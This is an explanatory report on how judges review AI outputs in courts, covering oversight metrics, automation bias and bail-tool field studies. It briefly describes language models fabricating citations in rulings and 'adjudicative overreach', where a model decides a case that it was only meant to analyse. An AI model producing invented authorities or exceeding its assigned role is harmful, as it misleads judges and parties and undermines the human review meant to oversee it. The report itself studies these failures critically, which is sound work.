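# Judges correcting court AI: whether review catches errors and whether the systems learn from it

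## What AI does in courts and what a judge's correction is for

Courts in Brazil, China, the United States and elsewhere use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that judges and their staff used to do alone. Software estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, finds earlier cases that resemble a new one, checks whether a filing meets the legal requirements, and writes summaries and first drafts of rulings. Rules that allow these tools tend to keep a person in charge of the result. Since 2025, Brazil's National Council of Justice, which supervises the country's courts, has required human review before AI-written text enters a judicial decision, according to *JudgeGPT* (2025), a comparison of the three countries by Ferrari, Narang and Chien.

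Wherever judges review AI outputs, they are supposed to notice a wrong output and correct it before it harms anyone. In some places, their corrections are also supposed to make the system more accurate in later cases. That requires a correction loop, an arrangement in which the court records judges' corrections and someone uses the record to change the system.

### The tools a judge may have to check

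A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again, and the judge sees it before deciding. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission gives judges such a score through its Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, and *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), an interview study, describes their resistance to it. A wrong score is hard to spot in a single case. Suppose a score gives a man a 20% chance of rearrest and the police arrest him a month later. The estimate may still have been sound, because it implies that about one in five such people will be rearrested. The error is visible only across a group, for instance if 40% of the people with that score are rearrested. A judge can catch more ordinary errors from one file, such as a conviction that belongs to somebody else.

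Similar-case search looks for earlier decisions or pending appeals that raise the same question as a new case. Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional matters, the Superior Court of Justice, built a system, Athos, that groups appeals with similar legal questions so that the court can settle them through a single binding precedent. Such a search may wrongly group appeals that use similar words but raise different legal questions. It may also miss a case, which is harder for a reviewer to notice because the results don't show what was left out.

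A checklist reviewer compares a filing with a fixed list of legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built one with judges and attorneys of the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, which they describe in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. A default judgment is a judgment against a defendant who has not responded, and defendants in that court respond in only 6% of debt-collection cases. Staff attorneys have about four minutes per case to verify over a dozen requirements. Their tool, the "Default Assistant", breaks seven of these requirements into smaller questions, marks each one "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", and cites supporting passages from the filings. It can err by marking a claim as timely when the creditor sued more than four years after the last payment, or by flagging a sound claim as defective. On its own, the tool was right 87%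 to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement.

The fourth kind is the drafting assistant, a language-model tool that researches, summarises or writes text for a judge. Brazil's Supreme Court has one called MARIA, which drafts summaries and headnotes for the justices to edit and validate. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, told the Washington Post that he sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided the case (Wu, *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*).

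Errors in drafts are more varied than errors in checkmarks. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of language models on Korean judicial tasks, illustrates this with one Supreme Court decision. The Court held a mortgage contract void because a party lacked decision-making capacity, and it rejected the appellate court's reasoning. One model accepted a summary that said the Supreme Court agreed with the appellate court and treated capacity as something like an IQ threshold. Another accepted a summary that gave the right outcome but omitted the Supreme Court's rebuttal. *TriBench-Ko* also describes "adjudicative overreach", in which a model goes beyond analysing a case and decides it. Reviewers need different knowledge to catch different errors. Anyone can look up a citation to see whether the case exists, but a reviewer has to know the original decision to notice an omission.

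Such errors have reached signed rulings. In 2025 Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) reports that it contained fabricated quotes, mischaracterised rulings and a reference to a case that seemingly never existed. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi also had to correct a faulty ruling. Both judges attributed the mistakes to staff members' use of AI, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Admit to Using AI After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025). Attorneys alerted the judges to the errors, which any review in chambers had missed.

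### How the software produces an answer and how it changes

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word from patterns in a very large body of text. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) warns lawyers against treating such a program as a database of verified authorities, because it produces citations that are plausible continuations of the text, whether or not the cases exist. The program also chooses partly at random among likely continuations, so the same question can yield different answers.

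In a retrieval system, software searches the documents before a language model writes its answer. In the Los Angeles tool, software turns the scanned filings into text, stores them page by page, and fetches the four or ten pages that best match a requirement. A language model then picks out the relevant passages. The software looks for each passage in the original file and discards any it cannot find, and the model writes its recommendation from the rest. This check screens out invented quotations. The recommendation can still be wrong if the search fetches the wrong page, or if a genuine quotation does not support the conclusion.

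AI tools that search legal databases also make errors. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a preregistered 2024 evaluation in which commercial legal research tools with retrieval produced false or unsupported content on 17% to 33% of queries; for general-purpose models, earlier research put the figure at 58% or more. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters told Wu that their products have improved significantly since the 2024 evaluation. Among general-purpose models, the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, produced them more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) identifies over 1,000 court filings with invented citations and describes checking citations as largely manual work for attorneys, law clerks and judges.

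When a judge edits a draft, the model that wrote it does not change. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which change only when somebody trains the model again. One way to do this is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Each example has a label, the answer that the developers treat as correct, and training adjusts the numbers to make the labelled answers more likely.

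Developers can also improve a system without changing the model, by rewriting its instructions or changing how it searches. Worledge and colleagues adjusted the tool's search and writing instructions on 20 cases and kept another 168 aside for evaluation. This kind of evaluation, called a held-out test, is meant to show whether an improvement carries over to cases that were not used to develop it.

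### How many judges use AI

The best figures on American federal judges' use of AI come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Northwestern University researchers and a sitting judge. In December 2025 they sent a questionnaire to a random sample of 502, drawn from 1,738 bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 (22.3%) answered. Of the respondents, 61.6% had used in their judicial work at least one of the twelve AI tools it listed, but only 22.4% did so daily or weekly.

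These answers are not quite consistent. On a later question, 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work", but fifteen of those judges had already reported using a listed tool rarely, monthly or weekly. Jaitley and colleagues attribute this to oversight, infrequent use, or both. The survey also did not define "AI", and a judge who searches Westlaw, a standard legal research service, may not think of its AI features as AI.

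The judges' main use of AI was research, at 30.0%, followed by document review at 15.5%. Only 1.8% said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases, and the same share said they used it to make decisions. A larger share, 39.8%, said others in their chambers used AI for legal research. Some did not know what their staff used. One judge described a memo that a law clerk had asked an AI tool to write, out of curiosity, after finishing her own. Ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake. Knowing what staff use matters for any promise of review, because a judge who is unaware that AI wrote a draft has no particular reason to check it for AI errors.

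Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) quotes Linna as saying that, to the researchers' knowledge, no earlier study of AI use had a random sample of federal judges. The results could still be skewed by who chose to reply, since judges interested in AI may have been more likely to respond, or those who use it may have stayed silent. Only six appeals judges took part, and the survey excludes state judges, who are the majority of judges in the United States. For China, the Blavatnik School of Government's *China* (2025) reports the Supreme People's Court's goal that every court use AI by the end of 2025, but this is a target for courts and gives little indication of how often judges use the tools.

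### The correction loop and the two jobs of a correction

A complete loop has five stages. The Los Angeles tool can serve as an illustration, on the supposition that the court had built such a loop around it:

1. The system produces an output. It marks a creditor's claim as timely and cites the payment date in the complaint.
2. The judge reviews the output, opens the account statement, and sees that the last payment came a year earlier, which makes the claim too late.
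3. The court records the correction: the original output, the judge's answer, the page that settles the matter and, ideally, the reason.
4. Developers use the record to change the system. They might fine-tune the model, or alter the search so that it always fetches the account statement.
5. Developers test the new version on cases that they did not use for the change, and the court decides whether to adopt it.

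The judge's correction protects the debtor in this case and is meant to reduce errors in later ones. Either can happen without the other. Suppose the judge refuses the default judgment and nobody records why. The debtor is protected, but the tool makes the same mistake in another file the following week, and an attorney with only four minutes for the file may approve it. Or suppose the judge approves the wrong output and the court enters judgment. Six months later an audit finds the error, and the developers use it to change the system, which then passes its test. Later debtors benefit, but the creditor has already taken part of the first debtor's wages.

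Judge Neals withdrew his faulty opinion and adopted a written policy against using generative AI for legal research and drafting in his chambers. Such a ban may prevent a repeat in one judge's chambers, but it leaves the software unchanged for everyone else.

The two jobs also need different things from the judge. To protect the party, the judge only has to reach the right result and need not explain what the system got wrong. To improve the system, developers need a record of the correction, and the answer in it has to be correct because it may become a training label. An override is any decision that departs from the system's recommendation. Judges override for many reasons, such as knowing a fact that was never in the file or preferring a different wording. If developers count every override as a system error, they will train the system to change some outputs that had nothing wrong with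 them.

A judge's approval is also unreliable as a training label. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 randomly sampled requests for default judgment. Six had defects that should have ruled out judgment, but the court had rejected none of the 92. A system trained on those decisions would have learned to pass the defective filings too. The researchers therefore had each case relabeled by three law-student research assistants and treated the majority answer on each requirement as correct.

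### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and rubber-stamping

Automation bias means following a system's advice, or failing to act when it gives none, despite available evidence that the system is wrong. Worledge and colleagues regard it as most damaging when people accept a wrong recommendation on a task they would have got right alone. The judge in the example above would show automation bias by accepting the tool's answer even after seeing the earlier date on the account statement.

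Rubber-stamping is approving outputs without the scrutiny that would reveal their errors, as when the judge never opens the statement. Judges may do this because they trust the machine, have a heavy caseload, or face pressure from their employer. Ferrari and colleagues, drawing on a forthcoming paper, report that FaXin, the Chinese judiciary's national AI model, issues an alert for supervisory review whenever a judge's decision differs from its recommendation, and that the record counts in the judge's performance review. This gives judges a reason to agree with the model even when they are unconvinced.

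Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, is rejecting a system's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. The Pennsylvania judges who resisted their risk score would count as averse only if the score was more accurate than they were, and asking them cannot establish that. A reviewer who distrusts the tool may catch more of its mistakes but also change some of its right answers to wrong ones, so the number of errors left after review depends on both.

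## How to tell careful review from rubber-stamping

A court that stores judges' decisions next to the system's outputs can calculate the override rate, the share of outputs that judges depart from, without further research. A rate of zero is a bad sign. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on oversight of AI in software development, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing it. A rate above zero is harder to interpret, because it counts both corrections of wrong outputs and changes that make correct outputs wrong.

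### What the override rate hides

Three quantities determine how many errors remain after review. The system's error rate, e, is the share of its outputs that are wrong before review. The catch rate, d, is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The harmful override rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong.

Suppose that every output is simply right or wrong, like a checkmark that can only read "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", so that changing a wrong one always makes it right. The errors left after review are the wrong outputs that the reviewer missed plus the right outputs that the reviewer spoiled:

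final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The overrides are the wrong outputs that the reviewer fixed plus the right ones that the reviewer spoiled:

override rate = ed + (1 − e)f

Two reviewers can therefore have the same override rate and leave very different numbers of errors. In this invented example, each checks 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
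| Wrong outputs fixed | 60 | 10 |
| Wrong outputs missed | 40 | 90 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 18 | 68 |
| Total overrides | 78 | 78 |
| Errors left after review | 58 | 158 |

If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a reviewer who catches 60% of the wrong outputs and spoils 2% of the right ones changes about 78 outputs. A reviewer who catches 10% and spoils about 7.6% also changes about 78, but leaves more errors than rubber-stamping all 1,000 would. Real judges can differ in a similar way. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that more and less skilled bail judges overrode a risk tool at similar rates.

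Review helps if the final error rate is lower than e. This happens when ed > (1 − e)f, meaning the reviewer fixes more outputs than they spoil, so more than half of the overrides must be corrections. Of the 78 overrides, 60 are corrections for Reviewer A and 10 for Reviewer B. An auditor who checked only the overridden outputs could therefore tell whether review had reduced errors, but not how many errors the reviewer had missed.

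The condition treats all errors as equally bad. If a court considers a wrongful judgment against a debtor worse than a wrongful refusal that the creditor can cure by filing again, it should give the wrongful judgment more weight. Overrides are also harder to count in drafts, where a judge may replace an invented citation with a real one that doesn't support the point. This adds an override but leaves the point unsupported.

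### Why a better system can make review harmful

Suppose the developers improve the system so that only 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and Reviewer A works as before. Reviewer A fixes 60% (d) of the wrong outputs, which is 12, but spoils 2% (f) of the 980 right ones, which is about 20. The court ends up with about 28 errors after review, compared with 20 without it. Reviewer A reduces errors only if the system's error rate is above f/(d + f), or about 3.2%. Below that rate, the court would have fewer errors if Reviewer A approved everything.

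In practice, the catch rate d and the harmful override rate f would probably change too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on controlling AI output when errors have serious consequences, cites evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so d would fall as the system improves and errors become rarer. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. But a reviewer who learns to trust the system may override it less, which would lower f. If Reviewer A's f fell to 1% and d stayed at 60%, review would fix 12 outputs and spoil about 10, so it would still help slightly. A court can't assume that measurements from one version of a system hold for the next.

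A court can't fix poor review by telling judges to override more often. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models how well a person distinguishes right advice from wrong separately from how inclined the person is to accept advice in general. A quota of overrides would change only the inclination, so judges would reject more wrong outputs but also more right ones. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews the evidence and concludes that people's judgments about when to depart from an algorithm's advice are typically incorrect, so a quota could easily do more harm than good.

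### The selective labels problem

Calculating d and f requires knowing the right answer for each output. In a default-judgment case, a lawyer can usually find it in the filings. With a risk score, the right answer depends on what the defendant would do if released, and the court learns that only for the people it releases. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose a tool recommends detaining a defendant and the judge releases him. If he attends every hearing and the police don't arrest him again, the override looks right. If the tool instead recommends release and the judge detains him, he can't miss court or commit a crime outside jail, so nobody learns whether detaining him prevented any harm.

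*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge chooses between cash bail and a "signature bond", which is release without a deposit. In 948 cases the judge saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores, and departed from it 232 times. In 162 of these the judge gave a signature bond where the tool recommended cash bail, so the researchers could see how the defendant behaved on that bond. In the other 70 the judge required cash bail where the tool recommended a signature bond. Some of those defendants may have paid and gone home, but nobody knows how any of the 70 would have behaved on a signature bond.

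Judges probably act on information that is missing from the data, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out, so the outcomes of released defendants may not show what detained defendants with the same score would have done. If a judge detains a man because he threatened a witness in the courtroom, released men with the same score are a poor guide to how he would have behaved. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes another way to fill in missing outcomes, which is to assume a bad one wherever several decision-makers consistently refuse. That would be useless for testing judges, since it assumes they were right. According to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), every method of filling in these outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

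Where a court assigns cases roughly at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, so the lenient judges' cases show what happens when people whom strict judges would detain are released. Suppose judges who release 80% of low-scoring defendants see 10% of those released miss court or get rearrested, while judges who release 90% see 12%. Extending the line suggests 14% if judges released everyone. Angelova and colleagues made such estimates at many score cutoffs in a large mid-Atlantic city. They then compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, so a judge who releases 70% of defendants is compared with a tool that releases the 70% with the lowest scores. Otherwise a strict judge would seem skilful just for releasing fewer people. The method works only if the extrapolation is sound and the researchers are right about what judges are trying to prevent.

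The Dane County trial randomly showed or hid the advice, and the judge made the decision either way. Researchers still can't identify which demands for cash bail were needless, but they can tell whether the advice raised or lowered the number. Because the split is random, both groups should contain about the same share of defendants who would behave well on a signature bond. Imagine 1,000 cases in each group. If the judge gives a signature bond to 560 well-behaved defendants with the advice and 540 without it, needless cash bail must have fallen by 20, whatever the total number of well-behaved defendants. If the number who get the bond and then misbehave rises from 120 to 130, the advice has prevented 20 errors and caused 10.

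This reasoning fails if defendants learn that the judge saw a score and change their behavior as a result. It also fails if advice in one case influences the judge in the next, a risk that Ben-Michael and colleagues tried to limit by using only first arrests. Because the result is a difference between two groups, it shows whether providing the advice helped, but not how many errors the judge made in total.

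No court in these studies let the tool decide alone, so researchers can only calculate a range for how well it would have done. In 70 Dane County cases, the judge demanded cash bail and the tool recommended a signature bond. If all 70 defendants would have misbehaved on a signature bond, the tool made 70 more errors than the judge in these cases, and if none would have, it made 70 fewer. That is a range of 140 errors in 948 cases, or 14.8 percentage points. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that data from both groups in the trial can narrow the range. Even a wide range is useful if the tool does worse than the judge at both ends.

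### Measures a court could use

Organisations often check human review against a list of safeguards, such as whether reviewers have been trained on automation bias. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that an organisation can satisfy such a list even if its reviewers are bad at finding errors. The alternative is to test whether reviewers find errors, which costs more and requires expertise in running studies. The measures below differ in cost and in which of the three quantities they show.

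#### Blind re-decision

In a blind re-decision, a judge decides a case without seeing the system's output, and the court compares that decision with one made after seeing it. The blind decision can come from a second judge, or from the same judge recording a view before the output appears, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends. Comparing two groups of cases in Dane County gives similar information. The judge disagreed with the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when it was hidden and in 24.5% when it was visible. The recommendation apparently changed some decisions, but the judge did not simply copy it. A drop from 30% to almost nothing would have raised a serious suspicion of rubber-stamping.

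Having a judge decide a case again without seeing the AI's output shows how much the output influences judges, but not which decision was right when the two differ. Two judges may also decide the same case differently with no AI involved, so a court that uses a second judge needs to know how often that happens before it attributes a difference to the system.

#### Audit by independent labels

In an audit, qualified people who haven't seen the system's output work out the right answers for a sample of cases. This can provide all three quantities if the sample includes approved outputs as well as overridden ones. Otherwise the auditors won't find the errors that reviewers missed. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends in its guidance *Human review* that organisations log each override and the reason for it. Such a log is useful for finding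 harmful overrides, but it doesn't record missed errors.

Audits become less informative as errors become rarer. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, gives 10% as an example sampling rate in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). If 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a random 10% sample will contain about two wrong outputs. With two, the measured catch rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. To measure the rate more precisely, a court would have to collect cases for much longer or sample more heavily where it expects errors.

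The Los Angeles team used independent labels on real court files to find defective requests that the court had let through, although that audit covered staff working without the AI tool. This method suits fixed legal requirements but is harder to apply to a summary or a draft ruling, where two competent lawyers may disagree about whether an omission matters.

#### Planted errors

In a planted-error test, the organisers slip outputs they know to be wrong into a reviewer's work and count how many the reviewer catches. With 50 planted errors, a court can estimate d fairly well even if the system itself almost never fails. If the organisers also include outputs they know to be right, they can estimate f. The EDPS recommends recording accuracy and speed in such exercises, and running them only where they can't harm anyone. In a court, that would mean using closed cases or copies, or stopping the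 decision before it takes effect. The ICO suggests a related exercise, "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information.

The results of a test with planted errors depend on how realistic the errors are. A reviewer may catch every wrong date and still miss a summary that leaves out half the court's reasoning. Planting many errors also makes them more common than in normal work, and reviewers who know about the test may read more carefully while it lasts.

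A software fault in American child-welfare work once created something close to a planted-error test. Call workers, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to pass on for investigation, were shown miscalculated risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) compared these with the scores the workers should have seen. Workers passed on 57% of the reports that the system wrongly marked for mandatory investigation, a smaller share than for reports it marked correctly. They followed the wrong score more often than not, but they used other information to spot some of the errors. No comparable test on judges' live cases appears to have been published.

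#### Time spent

Review time is easy to record, and a very short time can rule out careful review. The Los Angeles attorneys' four minutes per case come to less than 20 seconds for each requirement. If someone approves a 30-page file in ten seconds, they haven't read it. A long time is weak evidence of careful review, since the reviewer may have been struggling with the software or answering the phone.

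An average review time can also hide rubber-stamping of some outputs. A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruiting manager who reads the applications that a tool has marked green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Her average time per application might look reasonable. A court should therefore compare review times across kinds of output, such as "Satisfied" and "Not Satisfied".

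#### Human alone, system alone and the two together

The condition ed > (1 − e)f compares reviewed outputs with unreviewed ones. A court deciding whether to buy a system also needs to know how many errors its judges make without it. Reviewer A cut the errors from 100 to 58, but if Reviewer A would have made only 50 errors deciding the same 1,000 cases alone, the court was better off before it had the system.

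*Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on criminal-court risk tools, treats a tool's accuracy, its performance against human predictions, and its effect on judges' decisions as separate questions. A tool that outperforms judges can still fail to improve their decisions if they follow it in the wrong cases. The most direct example from a working court is the Dane County trial, which compared the judge's decisions with and without the advice and used bounds for the tool alone. Such a comparison requires many cases and a judge willing to receive the advice in a random selection of them. Its result is an average, so a few excellent reviewers may go unnoticed among many poor ones.

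## Whether judges improve on risk scores when they override them

Most field evidence on judges who use machine advice comes from bail and sentencing in the United States, where the advice is a risk score, a simple tool by current standards. In their review of this research, Dyevre and Ahmad Shahvaroughi find that most of the scores use older statistical methods rather than machine learning. The Public Safety Assessment, for instance, adds up points for nine facts about a defendant.

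The main studies cover judges in Kentucky, Virginia, Dane County and a large mid-Atlantic city. In all four places, judges often overrode their tools' advice. It is harder to establish whether the overrides improved decisions, and the two studies that tested this most directly had different results. The judge in Dane County demanded needless cash bail less often than the tool would have, while about 90% of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their tool.

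### Kentucky and Virginia

Megan Stevenson studied Kentucky in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), which Angelova and colleagues cite as evidence that judges frequently override risk tools. Her study is observational, so cases were not randomly assigned to come with a score. A change in release rates after courts adopt a tool may therefore have another cause, such as a new law.

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. The instrument recommends some of them for diversion, a sentence other than incarceration. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac examined how judges used it. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges often overrode it and that its influence shrank over time.

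The score's influence on judges declined over time, which suggests that they weren't increasingly rubber-stamping it. But the decline doesn't show that their review improved. Judges may have learned where the tool goes wrong, or they may have gone back to deciding as they did before the tool.

The overrides give some reason for concern. A defendant's age, marital status and employment predicted departures from the advice, and these departures tended to be lenient. Race also predicted departures, but Black defendants received longer sentences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think bias against members of another group may explain the longer sentences.

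Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation for diversion. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. This estimate is tentative because it assumes that the imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score.

Even a perfect simulation would not show whether the overrides were errors, because a sentencing judge may lawfully consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk. For example, a judge may send a man with a low score to prison for a brutal assault while agreeing that he is unlikely to do it again.

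### One judge in Dane County

The Dane County trial avoids the main weakness of observational studies because the choice of cases in which the judge saw the advice was close to random. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the procedure in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. A court employee numbered each case as it arrived, and staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every one. They gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them if the case number was even, and no printout if it was odd. Prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group, because only the clerk who assigned the numbers knew which ones were pending.

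The judge had information that could help correct the tool. Every file contained a police officer's sworn account of the events that led to the arrest. The defence lawyer sometimes added how long the defendant had lived in the area and whether he had a job or family there. The prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest.

Ben-Michael and colleagues report how the judge's decisions lined up with the recommendations in 1,891 first-arrest cases.

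| Tool's recommendation and judge's decision | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond recommended and given | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond recommended, cash bail required | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail recommended and required | 149 | 173 |
| Cash bail recommended, signature bond given | 195 | 162 |
| Total cases | 943 | 948 |

The judge gave 705 signature bonds in each group, and the groups were almost the same size. The judge agreed with the tool more often when its advice was visible, so the advice seems to have changed who received a signature bond but not how many people did.

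The advice changed some decisions, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found that it did not significantly change the share that were wrong. They counted both needless cash bail and signature bonds that ended in misconduct as errors. The result was the same for missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes, which they tested separately.

The researchers also looked separately at cases where the tool recommended cash bail. If seeing the advice had helped the judge spot its mistakes, the judge should have correctly given signature bonds more often in the group with the printout. They found no significant improvement there either, and concluded that the judge "does not necessarily override the PSA recommendations correctly".

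The tool on its own would have required cash bail from more people who didn't need it than the judge did, across the whole range of possible outcomes that the researchers calculated. Whether that makes the tool worse overall depends on how bad a needless demand for cash is compared with a wrongly granted signature bond. For missed court dates, the data favour the judge if the needless demand is at least 1.63 times as bad. For new violent crime, they favour the judge even if it is only 0.35 times as bad. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data clearly favoured the tool.

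Overriding the recommendations therefore helped in a limited sense, since a judge who followed every one would probably have required cash bail from more people without good reason. But the judge did about equally well without seeing any recommendations, so the tool did not measurably improve accuracy.

In their earlier analysis, Imai and colleagues found what they call suggestive evidence that the advice made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. The overall effect on decisions was small.

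The largest limitation is that a single judge handled all the cases, as *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out. Nearly two thousand cases provide a good deal of evidence about that judge but very little about how much judges differ. The results also rest on interim data from around 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method, not as final findings.

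### Sixty-two judges in one city

Angelova and colleagues could compare judges with one another. Their data cover 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The local tool scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention only for defendants with the highest new-arrest score, about 16% of cases.

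The judge sees the scores in a report that also contains facts the tool doesn't use, such as the defendant's address, a detailed description of the charges, and any concerns a pretrial officer noted. Judges in this city generally decide from the report before the hearing. The hearing is a video call that usually lasts less than five minutes, and the judge typically doesn't ask the defendant any questions. This helped the researchers because it meant the report contained most of what the judge knew when deciding.

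#### How often they overrode the tool

The judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. Out of 1,000 defendants, they would detain about 100 whom the tool recommended releasing and release about 85 whom it recommended detaining.

The judges still took the tool into account. Its recommendation switches from release to detention when the new-arrest score rises from 5 to 6, and the share of defendants released drops by nearly 14 percentage points at that threshold.

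The people whom judges released against the tool's advice missed court or were rearrested at a rate 14.8 percentage points higher than low-risk people released in line with it. That alone doesn't show that the judges were wrong, because a lenient judge may know that these people are riskier and think the risk worth taking.

#### How the researchers judged the overrides

A judge may override the tool because she wants to release more people than its designers did, or because she disagrees with it about who is risky. Only the second reason tests whether she can find its errors. Comparing judge and tool at the same release rate, as Angelova and colleagues do, isolates it:

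effect of overriding = misconduct rate among people the judge released − misconduct rate if the tool had chosen the same number of people

"Misconduct" means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants and 17% of those released commit misconduct. If releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have led to a rate of 14%, her overrides raised the misconduct rate by three percentage points. If she had only moved the tool's cutoff and kept its ranking of defendants, the effect would be zero.

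The measure gives one net result for all of a judge's overrides, so a judge with a bad result may have made many good overrides and even more bad ones.

#### What they found

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the average rate. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. If the tool had chosen whom to release while keeping the judges' release rates, the city would have had about 300 fewer cases of misconduct a year.

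They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen the same number of defendants at random. The judges detained 17% of defendants, and 15.9% of those they released committed misconduct. The estimated rate if the city had released everyone is 14.7%, so the group the judges released was riskier than defendants as a whole. Releasing everyone would still have produced more misconduct in total, about 147 cases per 1,000 defendants instead of about 132, because more people would have been free to commit it.

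The comparison with random choice is much less certain than the comparison with the tool. The 69% estimate has a standard error of 14.1 percentage points, compared with 6.1 points for the 90% estimate. The true share behind the 69% could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of the judges.

Both figures depend on estimates of how detained people would have behaved if released, which the researchers drew from the records of lenient judges. If they had ignored the differences between judges, the data would have been compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the tool. When they extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge, and considered both the best and worst cases for everyone else, they still found that at least 87% did worse.

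The differences between judges aren't just luck either. Fifty-four judges had enough cases to measure their performance in both an earlier and a later period. When the misconduct rate predicted from a judge's early cases was one percentage point above the tool's, the judge's later rate was, on average, 0.69 points above it.

### What set the better judges apart

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others and didn't differ clearly from them in experience, gender, race, political affiliation or legal training. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but the researchers tested eight characteristics one at a time, so one modest association could easily be chance.

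The data are too noisy to identify which individual judges make up the 10% who beat the tool. Angelova and colleagues therefore classed a judge as low-skill if the estimated probability that she did worse than the tool was at least 90%, and all other judges as high-skill, so the high-skill group is larger than that 10%. On average, the high-skill group lowered misconduct by 1.5 percentage points compared with the tool, and the low-skill group raised it by 3.5.

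To find out where the difference came from, the researchers built a statistical model of each group's habits. It predicted whom the judges would release, using only the facts that the tool uses. They then compared each group of judges with its own model. Judges should do better than the model if they depart from their habits because they have noticed something useful, and worse if their departures are mostly noise.

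The two models performed almost identically, and both were slightly worse than the tool. So the two groups of judges used the criminal record and the other facts behind the score in much the same way. But the high-skill judges did better than their model, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. The difference seems to come from how judges used information outside the score.

#### What the weaker judges did with extra information

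Low-skill judges were much less likely than high-skill judges to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, or people for whom the pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a witness, even though these facts did predict misconduct.

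The groups also set different conditions for release. At the same risk score, low-skill judges required money bail 9.9 percentage points more often than high-skill judges. The report doesn't include what a defendant can afford, so a judge who guesses wrong may keep a low-risk person in jail for lack of money while a riskier one pays and is released. High-skill judges more often ordered supervision, drug or alcohol conditions, or no contact with the victim.

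Part of the high-skill judges' advantage may therefore come from these conditions rather than from better predictions. If treatment or supervision makes a defendant less likely to miss court, a judge who orders it will see a lower rate of misconduct among her defendants even if she is no better at predicting who is risky. The study wasn't designed to separate these two explanations.

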